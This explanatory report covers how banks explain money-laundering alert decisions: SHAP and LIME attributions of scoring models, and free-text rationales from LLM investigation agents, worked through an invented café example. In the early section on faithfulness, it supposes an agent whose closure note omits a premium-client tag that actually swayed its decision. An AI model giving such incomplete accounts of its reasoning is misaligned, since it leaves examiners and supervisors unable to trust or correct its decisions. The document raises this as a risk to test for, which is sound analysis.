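# Feature attributions and language-model rationales as explanations of money-laundering alert decisions

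## What does a bank have to explain about an alert?

Money laundering is the process of making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Governments require banks to watch for it, so banks use software that compares customers' payments with known warning patterns and raises an alert when account activity may need investigation. Most alerts are false positives, meaning that they prove harmless on review. FIS (2026), a US company that sells banks the systems on which they run accounts and payments, puts the industry's false-positive rate at 90 to 95 percent, citing a 2023 estimate by the research firm Datos Insights. FIS has a commercial interest in the figure because it uses it to help sell a product.

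Banks now use two kinds of artificial intelligence to work through their alerts. Machine-learning models score alerts by how likely they are to matter. More recently, banks have begun to use agents to investigate alerts. These are programs built on large language models that fetch records, read them and write up a conclusion. The explanation for a model's score is usually a feature attribution, which gives each of the model's inputs a signed share of one output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for producing one. The explanation for an agent's decision is a rationale, the agent's own free-text account of why it decided as it did.

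A bank has good reason to care whether these explanations accurately reflect the decisions behind them. Jarvis (2026) reported in *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* that, in November 2026, Bank of America's $1.2 billion deal with the US Treasury over anti-money-laundering failures worried compliance officers about what happens when a bank lacks empowered investigators and proper oversight of its monitoring technology.

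### From alert to disposition

An alert typically passes through detection, triage, investigation, documentation and a final decision, according to The Paypers (2026), a trade publication on payments.

Banks have traditionally detected money laundering with rules, which are fixed conditions, such as a customer's cash deposits this month exceeding some multiple of the usual amount. Rules are easy to state, but the technology news site CFOtech notes in its coverage of the German bank Commerzbank that rules engines tend to generate large volumes of alerts for staff to review by hand. Commerzbank announced in March 2026 that it would supplement its existing system with a risk model from the vendor Hawk, according to PYMNTS's *Commerzbank Taps Hawk to Fight Money Laundering With AI*. A bank's alerts can therefore come from rules, a model or both.

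Triage decides which alerts get attention first. A machine-learning model may give each alert an alert score, which indicates how likely the alert is to matter. The model computes the score from inputs called features, such as cash deposited this month or the age of the account. Banks usually train the model on old alerts and their outcomes, so in practice the score predicts whether investigators would escalate or report the alert. This is related to, but different from, whether a crime took place.

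Investigation takes most of the time. Analysts collect the customer file, the account history, data on counterparties, devices and logins, and any previous alerts. FIS cites a 2025 estimate by the vendor AnChain.AI that analysts spend 40 to 60 percent of investigation time assembling data before starting any analysis. FIS also divides the work into two levels that many banks would recognise. Level 1 is the initial triage of an alert, and Level 2 is a deeper case review if someone escalates it.

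The review ends in a disposition, the decision to close the alert, escalate it or report it. In the United States, a bank that suspects a crime files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. British banks send their reports to the National Crime Agency. Whoever makes the decision also records the reasons for it, and an examiner may read that record. Examiners work for bank supervisors, and they inspect banks and sample their alert decisions.

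### One café and three questions

In an invented example, a café has unusually high cash deposits this month, has sent wires to foreign counterparties it had never paid before, and changed owner within the last 90 days. A rule on cash deposits raises an alert, and the bank's model scores it 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent then reads the transactions, a supplier invoice and the customer file. It closes the alert and writes that summer trade explains the cash and that the invoice explains the wires, which paid a new supplier. The customer file also tags the café as a premium-service client, but the agent's note doesn't mention this.

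A request to "explain this alert" could mean at least three things here, and the answers lie in different places.

Someone might ask why the alert was raised. The café's cash deposits exceeded the limit in a rule, which anyone with the rule and the account statement can check with simple arithmetic. The foreign wires and the new owner did not contribute to the alert. If a model had raised it, the reason would be harder to find.

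The question might instead be why the score was 0.70 rather than, say, 0.20. The rule does not explain this, because the score depends on how the scoring model responds to its features. A feature attribution describes that response by dividing the score among the cash, the wires and the change of owner. The supplier invoice cannot appear in the attribution, however important it was to the case, because it was not an input to the model.

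If the model is well calibrated, about seventy of every hundred alerts that score 0.70 turn out to matter. With a false-positive rate of 90 to 95 percent across all alerts, the café's alert would then be seven to fourteen times as likely to matter as an average one. If the model is not calibrated, a score of 0.70 only ranks the alert above one that scored 0.60.

An examiner is more likely to ask why the bank closed the alert. An attribution of the score does not answer that question, because whatever pushed the score up to 0.70 is a reason for suspicion and can hardly be the reason for closing the alert. A high score is consistent with a closure, since the score came from a handful of numbers and the agent based its decision on documents it read afterwards. The closure resulted from how the agent processed those documents, and the agent's rationale offers an account of that.

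The three questions are easy to confuse because their answers end up in the same case file. A chart of feature shares explains the suspicion score, and a closure note explains the decision to close the alert. The two may be unconnected, even though a chart beside a fluent note looks like one complete explanation. Whether they are connected depends largely on whether the bank shows the score to the agent. If it does, a low score could become a reason for closing an alert, and the attribution would then bear indirectly on the disposition. If it does not, the score can affect the alert's place in the queue but not the agent's decision.

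### True in every fact and still unfaithful

Researchers who study explanations distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what determined the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Both differ from accuracy, which is whether the individual statements are true.

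A reviewer who checked the café's closure note line by line would find its claims accurate. The café does take more cash in summer, the invoice is genuine, and its total matches the wires. The note is also plausible, because an experienced analyst would expect seasonal trade and a new supplier to be behind such activity.

If the agent would have escalated the same file without the premium-service tag, then the tag helped decide the case, and the note is unfaithful even though it contains no false sentence. The agent could have reached its decision in several different ways and written the same note. The table shows three of them, with the season held fixed, and defines each by what the agent would have done if one item were missing from the file.

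| What moved the agent | Disposition without the tag | Disposition without the invoice | The note as an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice | Close | Escalate | Faithful |
| The invoice and the tag together | Escalate | Escalate | Partly faithful: it omits a cause |
| The tag | Escalate | Close | Unfaithful: the invoice changed nothing |

A reviewer who has only the note cannot tell which row applies. Reading the note more closely does not help, and neither does rechecking the invoice, which is genuine in every row. The rows differ in how the agent would behave on a file the bank never had. A counterfactual re-run can test this by repeating the decision with one input changed.

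The agent may have read several hundred items, and a useful note leaves out nearly all of them. Leaving out the café's telephone number is harmless because it had no effect on the decision. But if the premium tag affected the decision, the note should mention it. The tag records how the bank treats the customer commercially, and a supervisor would want to know that this had influenced a money-laundering decision. A compliance officer might argue that premium customers are safer because they have been through more checks. That argument would belong in the note, where others could dispute it.

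A note can also be faithful without being accurate or plausible. A note that read "closed because this is a premium client" would be faithful in the bottom row of the table, but it would alarm anyone who read it. If an agent misread the invoice total, relied on the wrong figure and reported it, the note would be faithful but contain a false statement. A bank that wants to be sure of its alert decisions has to check accuracy and faithfulness separately, and plausibility is a poor guide to either.

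The same distinction applies to feature attributions, but the output they explain is the score. An attribution is faithful if its shares reflect how the score depends on the features. It could be perfectly faithful to the score of 0.70 and still not explain why the alert was closed.

### How far agents have reached live work

Scoring models are the older and more settled technology. In a survey by Chartis Research, a firm that analyses risk technology, over 20 percent of banks had AI fully in operation in transaction monitoring, most commonly traditional machine learning and natural language processing. Agents were mostly still at the planning stage, and 84 percent of the firms meant to invest more in them over the next two to three years. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, because the term has no clear definition and the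 return can't be measured.

FIS offers the best-documented case. In May 2026 it announced that it was developing an investigation agent with Anthropic, and that the Canadian bank BMO and Amalgamated Bank of New York would be among the first to deploy it. Amalgamated Bank (2026) called the work a pilot and itself a design partner. In October FIS put the agent on sale to any US-based bank, including banks that were not already clients, and said deployment at Amalgamated was under way. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude models in FIS's private cloud.

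Amalgamated expects the agent to cut Level 1 review time by more than 90 percent, Level 2 investigation time by about 98 percent and the time to prepare a SAR narrative by more than 80 percent. These figures come from comparing the bank's current workflows with the agent's expected capabilities. The Paypers (2026) launch article describes them as projections, not measurements from live use, and PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* still reported the 98 percent figure as a projection in late November.

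FIS is more specific about controls. Every output is a recommendation, no case closes until an analyst confirms it, each statement links to the record it came from, and the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision. FIS says the agent can, for example, distinguish a seasonal spike in cash deposits from deposits deliberately kept just under the federal reporting threshold, which is very close to the café's case.

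Those links are a safeguard for accuracy. A reviewer could follow them from the café note to the invoice and the deposits and find no errors. But this check would miss the premium-service tag, because the agent never mentioned it and so there is no link to follow. The log has the same limit, since it records only the reasoning the agent wrote down.

Starling Bank, a British digital bank, seems to have gone further in handing over the decision. According to The Paypers, its agent takes an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it, produces the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has published no comparable figures on the quality of these decisions. It has not disclosed how much human review they get, how many alerts the agent handles, or what the false-positive rates and investigation times were beforehand. It also has not disclosed whether the agent runs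 on its own language model or an outside company's, although The Paypers says the bank owns the model. If nobody reviews a closure, the agent's audit trail may be the only account of it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Starling's supervisor, has fined the bank £28,959,426 for failings in its sanctions screening and for repeatedly opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

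McKinsey, the consultancy, comes closest to reporting results. In October 2026 it estimated that agents could cut the human effort in transaction-monitoring investigations by 30 to 50 percent, and said it had seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40 percent. Those figures come from an agency summary, The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, which doesn't name the banks or describe how the savings were measured. McKinsey's earlier article *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* put the gain at 15 to 20 percent where AI only assists human investigators. CafeF's *McKinsey* (2026), a Vietnamese financial press account of the firm's October findings on customer checks, says those findings rest mainly on projects at European banks in 2025 and 2026. McKinsey took part in those projects, so it is reporting on its own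 work.

McKinsey also found that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' reports when measured against predefined checklists. The café note would probably score well on such a test because it covers the cash, the wires and the supporting document. But a checklist covers only expected topics, so it would not check for an influence that nobody expected.

According to CafeF, the firm found that in customer checks the systems did better on tasks that data can easily verify and worse on tasks that called for judgment, such as deciding whether a customer's behaviour makes sense. The café's closure depends on that judgment. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports McKinsey's view that financial institutions often lack adequate metrics for assessing AI reasoning, although such tests are fairly easy to run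 because they need no labelled data. In published evaluations, repeated runs on the same input agreed between 72 and 100 percent of the time. One bank had set its minimum for consistency at 70 percent.

At the low end of that range, roughly one run in four gives a different answer. The evaluations covered customer checks, and their results may not carry over to alerts. But if the agent handling the café's alert behaved this way, it would close the alert on about three runs in four and escalate it on the rest, with the same season and invoice in the file each time. A note that presented those two facts as the explanation for the closure would be incomplete, even if there had been no premium-service tag.

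## How do SHAP and LIME explain an alert score?

The café's alert scored 0.70, and a bank that wants to explain that score will usually use SHAP or LIME. Both methods change the café's features, run the model again, record how much the score changes, and summarize the changes as one signed number per feature. They differ in which altered versions of the café they use and how much weight they give each one.

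Suppose the model has just three features: C for the month's high cash deposits, T for the transfers to new foreign counterparties, and N for the new owner. Switching a feature off means giving the café an ordinary value instead, such as typical cash or an unchanged owner. Three features make eight combinations, which the model scores like this:

| Unusual features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
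| C | 0.30 |
| T | 0.25 |
| N | 0.15 |
| C and T | 0.60 |
| C and N | 0.35 |
| T and N | 0.30 |
| C, T and N | 0.70 |

High cash adds 0.20 when nothing else is unusual, taking the score from 0.10 to 0.30. It adds 0.40 when the wires and the new owner are already present, taking the score from 0.30 to 0.70. The model treats cash coming in and money going abroad as much more suspicious together than apart. That may be sensible, but it means the effect of the cash has no single value.

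### Dividing up the score

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the game theory problem of how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players who help one another. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), applies his solution to models by treating the features as players and the score as the payoff.

The rule is to add the features one at a time, starting from the café with none of them, and note how much the score moves as each arrives. The amount depends on the order, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

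$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The bracket is the amount that *i* adds to the score when it joins *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

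With three features there are six orders:

| Order of adding | C adds | T adds | N adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, T, N | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C, N, T | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| T, C, N | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| T, N, C | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| N, C, T | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| N, T, C | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.292** | **0.242** | **0.067** |

Apart from rounding, the three averages must add up to 0.60, the gap between the ordinary café's 0.10 and this café's 0.70, because every order starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.70, so the three steps in each row add up to 0.60. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It means that the base value, which is the starting score, plus all the shares equals the model's output.

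Local accuracy lets an analyst check that the base value and the feature shares add up to the score. It does not show that the split is right, because giving each feature 0.20 would also add up to 0.60. To justify the split, Lundberg and Lee rely on two further properties. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no share. Consistency means that if the bank changes its model so that cash counts for at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, the share for cash cannot fall. They show that the Shapley value is the only additive split with all three properties.

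This result shows that there is only one split for a given table of eight scores. It doesn't show that an alert score has only one true explanation, because seven of the eight scores depend on what the bank puts in place of a missing feature. Only the bottom row of the table is the model's real output for the café.

### Compared with whom?

A model that expects three features cannot score a café with one of them missing. To leave a feature out, SHAP replaces its value with one from the background data, the comparison cases used to measure a feature's effect. So far the background has been one ordinary café. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sum up the choice of background as "Compared to what?" They argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should report the assumptions behind them.

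Now suppose the bank compares the café with another café that also has high cash but has no new foreign wires and has kept its owner. The base value is now 0.30. Swapping one café's high cash for the other's changes nothing, so C adds 0 in every order. T adds 0.30 if it comes before N and 0.35 if it comes after, for an average of 0.325. N adds 0.05 or 0.10, for an average of 0.075. These shares add up to 0.40, the gap between 0.30 and 0.70.

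| Background | Base value | C | T | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary café | 0.10 | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.067 |
| Café with high cash | 0.30 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| Both, counted equally | 0.20 | 0.146 | 0.283 | 0.071 |

The model, the alert and the 0.70 score are unchanged, but the first reason on the list is gone. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why this café scores higher than an ordinary café, and the second explains why it scores higher than a café that also handles a lot of cash. An analyst who saw only the second chart might conclude that the model had ignored the cash. Whoever prepares the chart can also influence which reasons appear by choosing the comparison group.

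Banks would normally use a sample of many cases as the background and average the shares calculated against each one, as in the bottom row of the table. A sample of all customers helps to explain why an account looks unusual, while a sample of past alerts helps to explain why one alert ranks above others in the queue. Using past alerts could mislead in the café's case, because most other alerts from the same cash-deposit rule would also have high cash. Against that background, the share for cash would shrink towards zero, even though cash deposits triggered the alert.

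### LIME fits a simple model around one case

LIME starts from a different idea. A complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case, so a simple model fitted to that neighbourhood could explain the case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off at random.
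2. Run the original model on each copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the case.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that it makes the smallest errors on the copies with the most weight.

The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. LIME uses only the original model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. Users can also limit the number of features in the simple model to keep the explanation short.

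The café has only eight versions, so there is no need to sample. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.05 and adds 0.2875 for C, 0.2375 for T and 0.0625 for N. These additions are close to the Shapley values, but the sum gives the café a score of 0.64, while the model gave it 0.70. A simple sum can't represent the extra score that the model adds for cash and wires together, so the fit spreads the error over all eight versions.

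LIME normally gives more weight to versions closer to the real café. Suppose each feature switched off halves a version's weight, so the real café has a weight of 1 and the version with no unusual features has a weight of one-eighth. The coefficients become 0.322, 0.272 and 0.072, and the prediction rises to 0.67.

| Weighting of the eight versions | C | T | N | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
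| All equal | 0.288 | 0.238 | 0.063 | 0.64 |
| Halved for each feature switched off | 0.322 | 0.272 | 0.072 | 0.67 |
| Lundberg and Lee's weights | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The bottom row comes from Lundberg and Lee, who worked out which weights make LIME's procedure return Shapley values. For three features, the fitted sum must match the model exactly on the full café and on the version with no unusual features, and the other six versions count equally. The fit then gives the same shares as averaging over the six orders. This procedure is called KernelSHAP, and like LIME it works on any model.

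Without those weights, someone has to decide how close a copy must be to the case to count much. *Explainable Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology (Pousette and Rosendal, 2024), reports that LIME's software uses a default neighbourhood width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and that the two researchers found no stated reason for that figure. If the neighbourhood is too wide, the simple model reflects the original model's general behaviour and explains little about the case. If it is too narrow, hardly any copies have enough weight to show what the features do.

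The version of LIME that Pousette and Rosendal used divides each continuous feature, such as cash deposits, into four bands with equal numbers of customers. It treats a copy as still having the feature if its value falls in the same band as the original. The coefficient for cash measures how much it mattered that the café was in the top quarter of customers by cash deposits. A café just inside that quarter and one with ten times as much cash would get the same kind of reason.

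A real scoring model has too many features for LIME to try every combination, so LIME samples them at random, and two runs on the same alert can give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation? (2019)* warns that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user. For the café, that would mean printing "predicts 0.64, actual score 0.70" next to the coefficients.

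### Why banks with boosted trees use TreeSHAP

The number of combinations doubles with every feature, from eight for three features to more than a billion for thirty. KernelSHAP uses only a sample of them, which brings back some of the random variation that affects LIME. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduces a way to calculate the exact values when the model consists of decision trees.

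A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and adds their outputs to get the score. Boosted trees do well on tables in which each column has a meaning of its own, and alerts usually reach a scoring model in this form. Lundberg and colleagues found that boosted trees beat both neural networks and linear models on three medical datasets. In a doctoral thesis, Oztas (2024) compared models on real transaction-monitoring data. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, did best at the later stage, where the data was already organised into cases. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, did better at the earlier stage, on unprocessed transactions.

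TreeSHAP, the exact method, relies on each tree testing only a few features. Most combinations of features end at the same few endpoints, so the algorithm can go through the tree once and track the proportion of combinations that would reach each endpoint. The score is a sum of trees, so each feature's share for the whole model is the sum of its shares for each tree. The work grows with the number of trees, the number of endpoints and the square of the trees' depth, instead of doubling with each added feature. On a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that a sampling method would have needed almost two days of processor time to get precise values. TreeSHAP also gives the same answer on every run.

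But TreeSHAP comes in two versions, and they can give different exact answers. A small invented tree, trained on 1,000 past alerts and separate from the café's scoring model, shows why. The tree first splits the alerts by whether cash is high. The 900 alerts without high cash get a score of 0.10. The other 100 are split by whether there are new foreign wires. The 60 without them get 0.30, and the 40 with them get 0.60. The café has both high cash and new foreign wires, so it gets 0.60, while the average for all 1,000 alerts is 0.132.

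To divide the difference among the features, TreeSHAP has to calculate what the tree would return given data on the café's cash but not its wires.

- **The path-dependent version** uses the counts stored in the tree. At the question about wires, 40 of the 100 alerts said yes, so it averages 0.30 and 0.60 in those proportions and gets 0.42.
- **The interventional version** takes the missing value from the background data, whatever the café's cash. If the background is all 1,000 alerts and 100 of them had new foreign wires, it counts 0.60 for only one alert in ten and gets 0.33.

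The path-dependent version gives cash 0.369 and wires 0.099, while the interventional version gives cash 0.324 and wires 0.144. Both pairs add up to 0.468, so both pass the local accuracy check. In this tree, alerts with high cash are also more likely to have new wires, and the path-dependent version attributes some of the wires' effect to cash. The two versions generally give different attributions when features are related.

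The version a bank gets can depend on its software settings. The path-dependent version was the default in the 2019 paper. A community copy of the SHAP documentation lists the interventional version as the default, with the path-dependent one used if the user supplies no background data. The main SHAP documentation now has an "auto" setting. A bank that updated the software or started supplying a background file could therefore alter the reasons on its alerts without changing the scoring model.

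The units can also be confusing. By default, the software explains the model's raw output, which for a boosted-tree classifier is normally the logarithm of the odds, not a score between 0 and 1. On that scale, the café's score goes from −2.20 to 0.85, and the shares are 1.45 for C, 1.21 for T and 0.38 for N. The ranking is the same, but an analyst who saw 1.45 next to a score of 0.70 could reasonably be puzzled. Lundberg and colleagues say that the path-dependent algorithm has no simple way to convert its values exactly to another scale, and they wrote the interventional version partly to solve this.

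### What reaches the analyst's screen

Analysts rarely see the full list of shares. Most systems keep only the few features with the largest shares and attach a short phrase, called a reason code, to each. For the café, the codes might be "cash deposits above normal", "new foreign counterparties" and "recent change of owner".

The Dutch online bank bunq uses SHAP to list the ten features that most raised the risk, with their weights. An analyst checks every flag, and either sends it to the financial intelligence unit or clears it and tells the developers why it was a false positive. This description comes from *Deeploy*, a vendor's case study that the British government published in December 2023. The vendor, also called Deeploy, is a start-up that sells software for running AI models. According to the case study, explanations cut the time per case by almost 90 percent. It does not describe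 how anyone measured this or separated the effect of the explanations from that of a better model. Analysts might also work faster simply because a chart looks plausible. The case study reports that calculating the explanations raised the cloud bill and that analysts had to wait for them.

Ten features may not be enough to explain a score. Pousette and Rosendal tested LIME and SHAP on a model with 31 features, and on average the top 15 were needed to account for most of the model's output. Their thesis did not test a live bank system, although data scientists at Swedbank gave feedback on it and it is sometimes described as a Swedbank example. The model was a graph neural network, which scores an account partly from its counterparties (the accounts it trades with), and it ran on 100,000 simulated accounts with about 1.7 million simulated transactions. To make SHAP and LIME work on it, Pousette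 and Rosendal changed the features of an account's counterparties along with its own. An attribution from such a model could list "high cash" as a reason for the café's score when much of the effect came from the café's counterparties. The thesis also found that the methods often ranked the features differently.

A bank can shorten the list without changing the total by combining the remaining features into one line. It can also group related features, but this can change which reason comes first. Suppose the bank puts the café's wires and new owner into a group called "changes in the business". Adding their shares gives the group 0.308, ahead of cash at 0.292, although cash came first when each feature was listed separately. If the bank instead recalculates the shares with the group as a single feature, the group and cash tie at 0.30 each.

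Google groups features in AML AI, the product it sells to banks for scoring money-laundering risk. Google Cloud's *Understand prediction outputs* explains that the product gives each customer a monthly score and divides it among "feature families", such as unusual wire activity. In its example, rapid movement of funds gets 0.8, card payments get 0.4 and outgoing wires get −0.2, and Google recommends starting the investigation with the rapid movement of funds. Google does not name the method that produces these values. Google Cloud's *AML output data model* describes a results table with columns for the customer, the period, and each family's name and value, but none for a base value, so a bank could not check local accuracy from that table alone. Google says that its scores are not probabilities of money laundering.

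Google Cloud's *Best practices for your investigation process* suggests that when a customer triggers a second alert, the bank can compare the new attribution with the old one to decide whether the behaviour has changed enough to need a fresh investigation. A bank that did this with SHAP would have to keep the background data fixed, because changing that data cut the café's share for cash from 0.292 to zero even though its behaviour stayed the same.

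SAS's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anti-Money Laundering* gives a fuller example of a single alert. SAS sells monitoring software to banks, so this is also a vendor account. In its SHAP chart, the model's estimate rises from a base value of 37 percent to 84 percent. The amount and number of the transactions pushed the estimate up, as did their being below 10,000. SAS reads this as structuring, in which a customer splits up deposits to stay under a reporting threshold. The customer's being a cash-intensive business pushed the estimate down.

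The base value of 37 percent seems high. At the false-positive rate that FIS cites, a well-calibrated model's predictions should average 5 to 10 percent over all of a bank's alerts. Such a base value would mean that the background data contained a much larger share of suspicious cases than the bank's real alerts do, or that the model's scores ran too high. SAS does not explain the figure, which may come from demonstration data, but a bank that saw it on its own system ought to find out why.

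SAS prefers SHAP to LIME for compliance work. It calls LIME "generally unsuitable for meeting compliance requirements", because the neighbourhood is hard to define and two very similar cases can get very different explanations. SAS also says that SHAP becomes exponentially slower with each added feature, although some implementations reduce the problem. TreeSHAP largely removes it for tree-based models. SAS's criticism of LIME is fair, but choosing SHAP's background data is as much a judgment as choosing LIME's neighbourhood. With SHAP, though, a bank can record the background data, keep it fixed and get the same explanation again.

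Reason codes also tend to leave out the features that lowered the score. Google reports that investigators find negative values difficult to use and that some of its customers hide them. The remaining values then no longer add up to the same total. In Google's example, all three values add up to 1.0, but the two positive ones add up to 1.2. Hiding negative values also removes the only part of an attribution that counts in favour of closing an alert. In SAS's example, the hidden item would be the cash-intensive business, which an analyst looking into a café's cash deposits would want to see.

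## What can an attribution get wrong or leave out?

Suppose a bank computes the café's Shapley values exactly, keeps its background data fixed and shows the analyst every share, including the negative ones. The attribution is then correct, but only in a narrow sense. It uses Shapley's averaging rule to divide among the features the gap between this model's score for the café and the model's average score on this background data.

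Readers usually infer more from the chart than it shows. If the café's cash were ordinary, the score would fall by 0.40, not by cash's share of 0.292. The share is lower because it averages over different orders in which features can be added, including those where cash is added before the wires and the new owner, whereas the café has all three. A share of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature, since cash got zero when the background was another cash-heavy café.

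The sign of an attribution can mislead people about how changing a feature would change the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with a single feature *x*, which averages zero, and an output of 2 − (*x* − 1)². A person with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2 against an average of 0, so *x* receives a share of +2. That person might conclude that a higher *x* would raise the output further, but the output peaks at *x* = 1, so any change lowers it. The same could happen with a bank's model trained to catch structuring, which might score deposits of $9,500 higher than deposits of $500 or $15,000. Deposit size would then get a large positive share at $9,500, even though a deposit of $15,000 would get a lower score.

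*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can credit an irrelevant feature and give nothing to a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for any number of features, there are yes-or-no functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. Both results depend on a strict definition of relevance, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of feature values that determines the output by itself.

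An invented rule flags an account if it has high cash or is new. The café has high cash and an old account, so cash alone is enough to raise the flag. If half of the background accounts have high cash and half are old, independently of each other, the Shapley values are +0.375 for cash and −0.125 for age. The negative value for age reflects that old accounts get fewer flags, but it would mislead an analyst who wants to know what was enough to raise this one. A bank has to decide whether its analysts need to know how each feature shifts the result relative to the background accounts or which features were enough to raise the flag.

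### Features that move together

The choice between TreeSHAP's two versions is part of a wider dispute about what it means to leave a feature out. One approach is to intervene, as the interventional version does. The other is to condition, which means averaging the score over only those customers who share the café's known features. If *S* is the set of known features, the two calculations are:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

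Here *f* is the model, *x* is the café, *X* is a random customer from the background, and *S̄* is the set of missing features. The two give the same answer when the features are independent of one another, which is rare in bank data.

Suppose a model uses only one feature, scoring a business 0.50 if it has new foreign wires and 0.10 if it does not. The bank knows whether each owner is foreign-born but has deliberately kept this out of the model. One business in five has new foreign wires, but among businesses with foreign-born owners, three in five do. The café has new foreign wires and a foreign-born owner.

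| How the calculation leaves a feature out | Base value | Foreign wires | Foreign-born owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Conditioning | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The owner's birthplace gets an attribution of 0.08 although the model never uses it. Learning the birthplace first raises the expected score from 0.18 to 0.34, because foreign-born owners are more likely to have the wires. Learning it after the wires doesn't change the expected score. The attribution is the average of these two changes, 0.16 and 0.

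The 0.08 for birthplace is false as an explanation of the score, because the café would score 0.50 wherever its owner came from. A file note that listed birthplace as a reason would record discrimination that the model did not directly commit. But the 0.08 is also a warning that the wires partly stand in for birthplace. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) see such attributions as a way to find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its builders excluded, although they note that a plain correlation analysis can do the same.

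The effect appeared in health data on 25,535 people. The model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and did not use body-mass index. Intervening gave body-mass index a share of zero, while conditioning gave it credit and reduced the shares of the features the model did use.

Chen and colleagues argue that neither intervening nor conditioning is right in general. In a test on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the ranking from intervening. In a test on gene data, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, conditioning found more of those 40. They call intervening "true to the model" and conditioning "true to the data". A bank that wants to explain why its model gave an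 alert a score of 0.70 should therefore intervene. Conditioning may be better for learning which facts about customers go together with laundering, but that is research on customers and does not explain an alert.

Intervening has its own problem, which Kumar and colleagues describe as evaluating the model on inputs outside its data. Many alert models include features that determine one another. For example, a café that makes 40 cash deposits averaging $900 has deposited $36,000. If SHAP replaces only the total with an ordinary $5,000, the model has to score a customer who cannot exist. The model was trained on no such cases, so its score is close to arbitrary, but that score still affects the shares SHAP assigns to the café's features.

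When attributions are computed by conditioning, adding a duplicate feature can change how the features rank. Suppose the expected score is 0.10 with nothing known, 0.30 with the cash known, 0.25 with the wires known and 0.60 with both. Cash gets an attribution of 0.275 and the wires get 0.225. If the bank adds a second cash feature that always has the same value as the first, each cash feature gets 0.125 and the wires get 0.25. The wires now rank first, although the model's scores haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues prove this effect in general and point out that two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on which features they counted.

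Researchers have proposed ways to avoid this choice. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) gives a decomposition that unifies the two approaches. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group attributions can succeed. This result is a better argument for Google's feature families than convenience, provided that correlated features are in the same family.

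### Patterns between accounts

A score can also depend on a combination of features, and Shapley values divide the combination's effect among them by a fixed rule. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets the same share, whatever its value. If the values are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets 6.67. Lundberg and colleagues' tree software can also calculate shares for pairs of features, so a bank that requests them can see that cash and wires add more to a score together than separately.

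Money laundering raises a harder problem because the evidence often lies in how money moves between accounts. Two accounts might each receive and send $27,000 in a month. One belongs to a consultant who has a single client and pays rent, tax and a mortgage. The other receives $900 from each of 30 accounts, all opened in the same week, and forwards everything to one company abroad. If the model's only features are the monthly totals, the two accounts get the same score and the same attribution.

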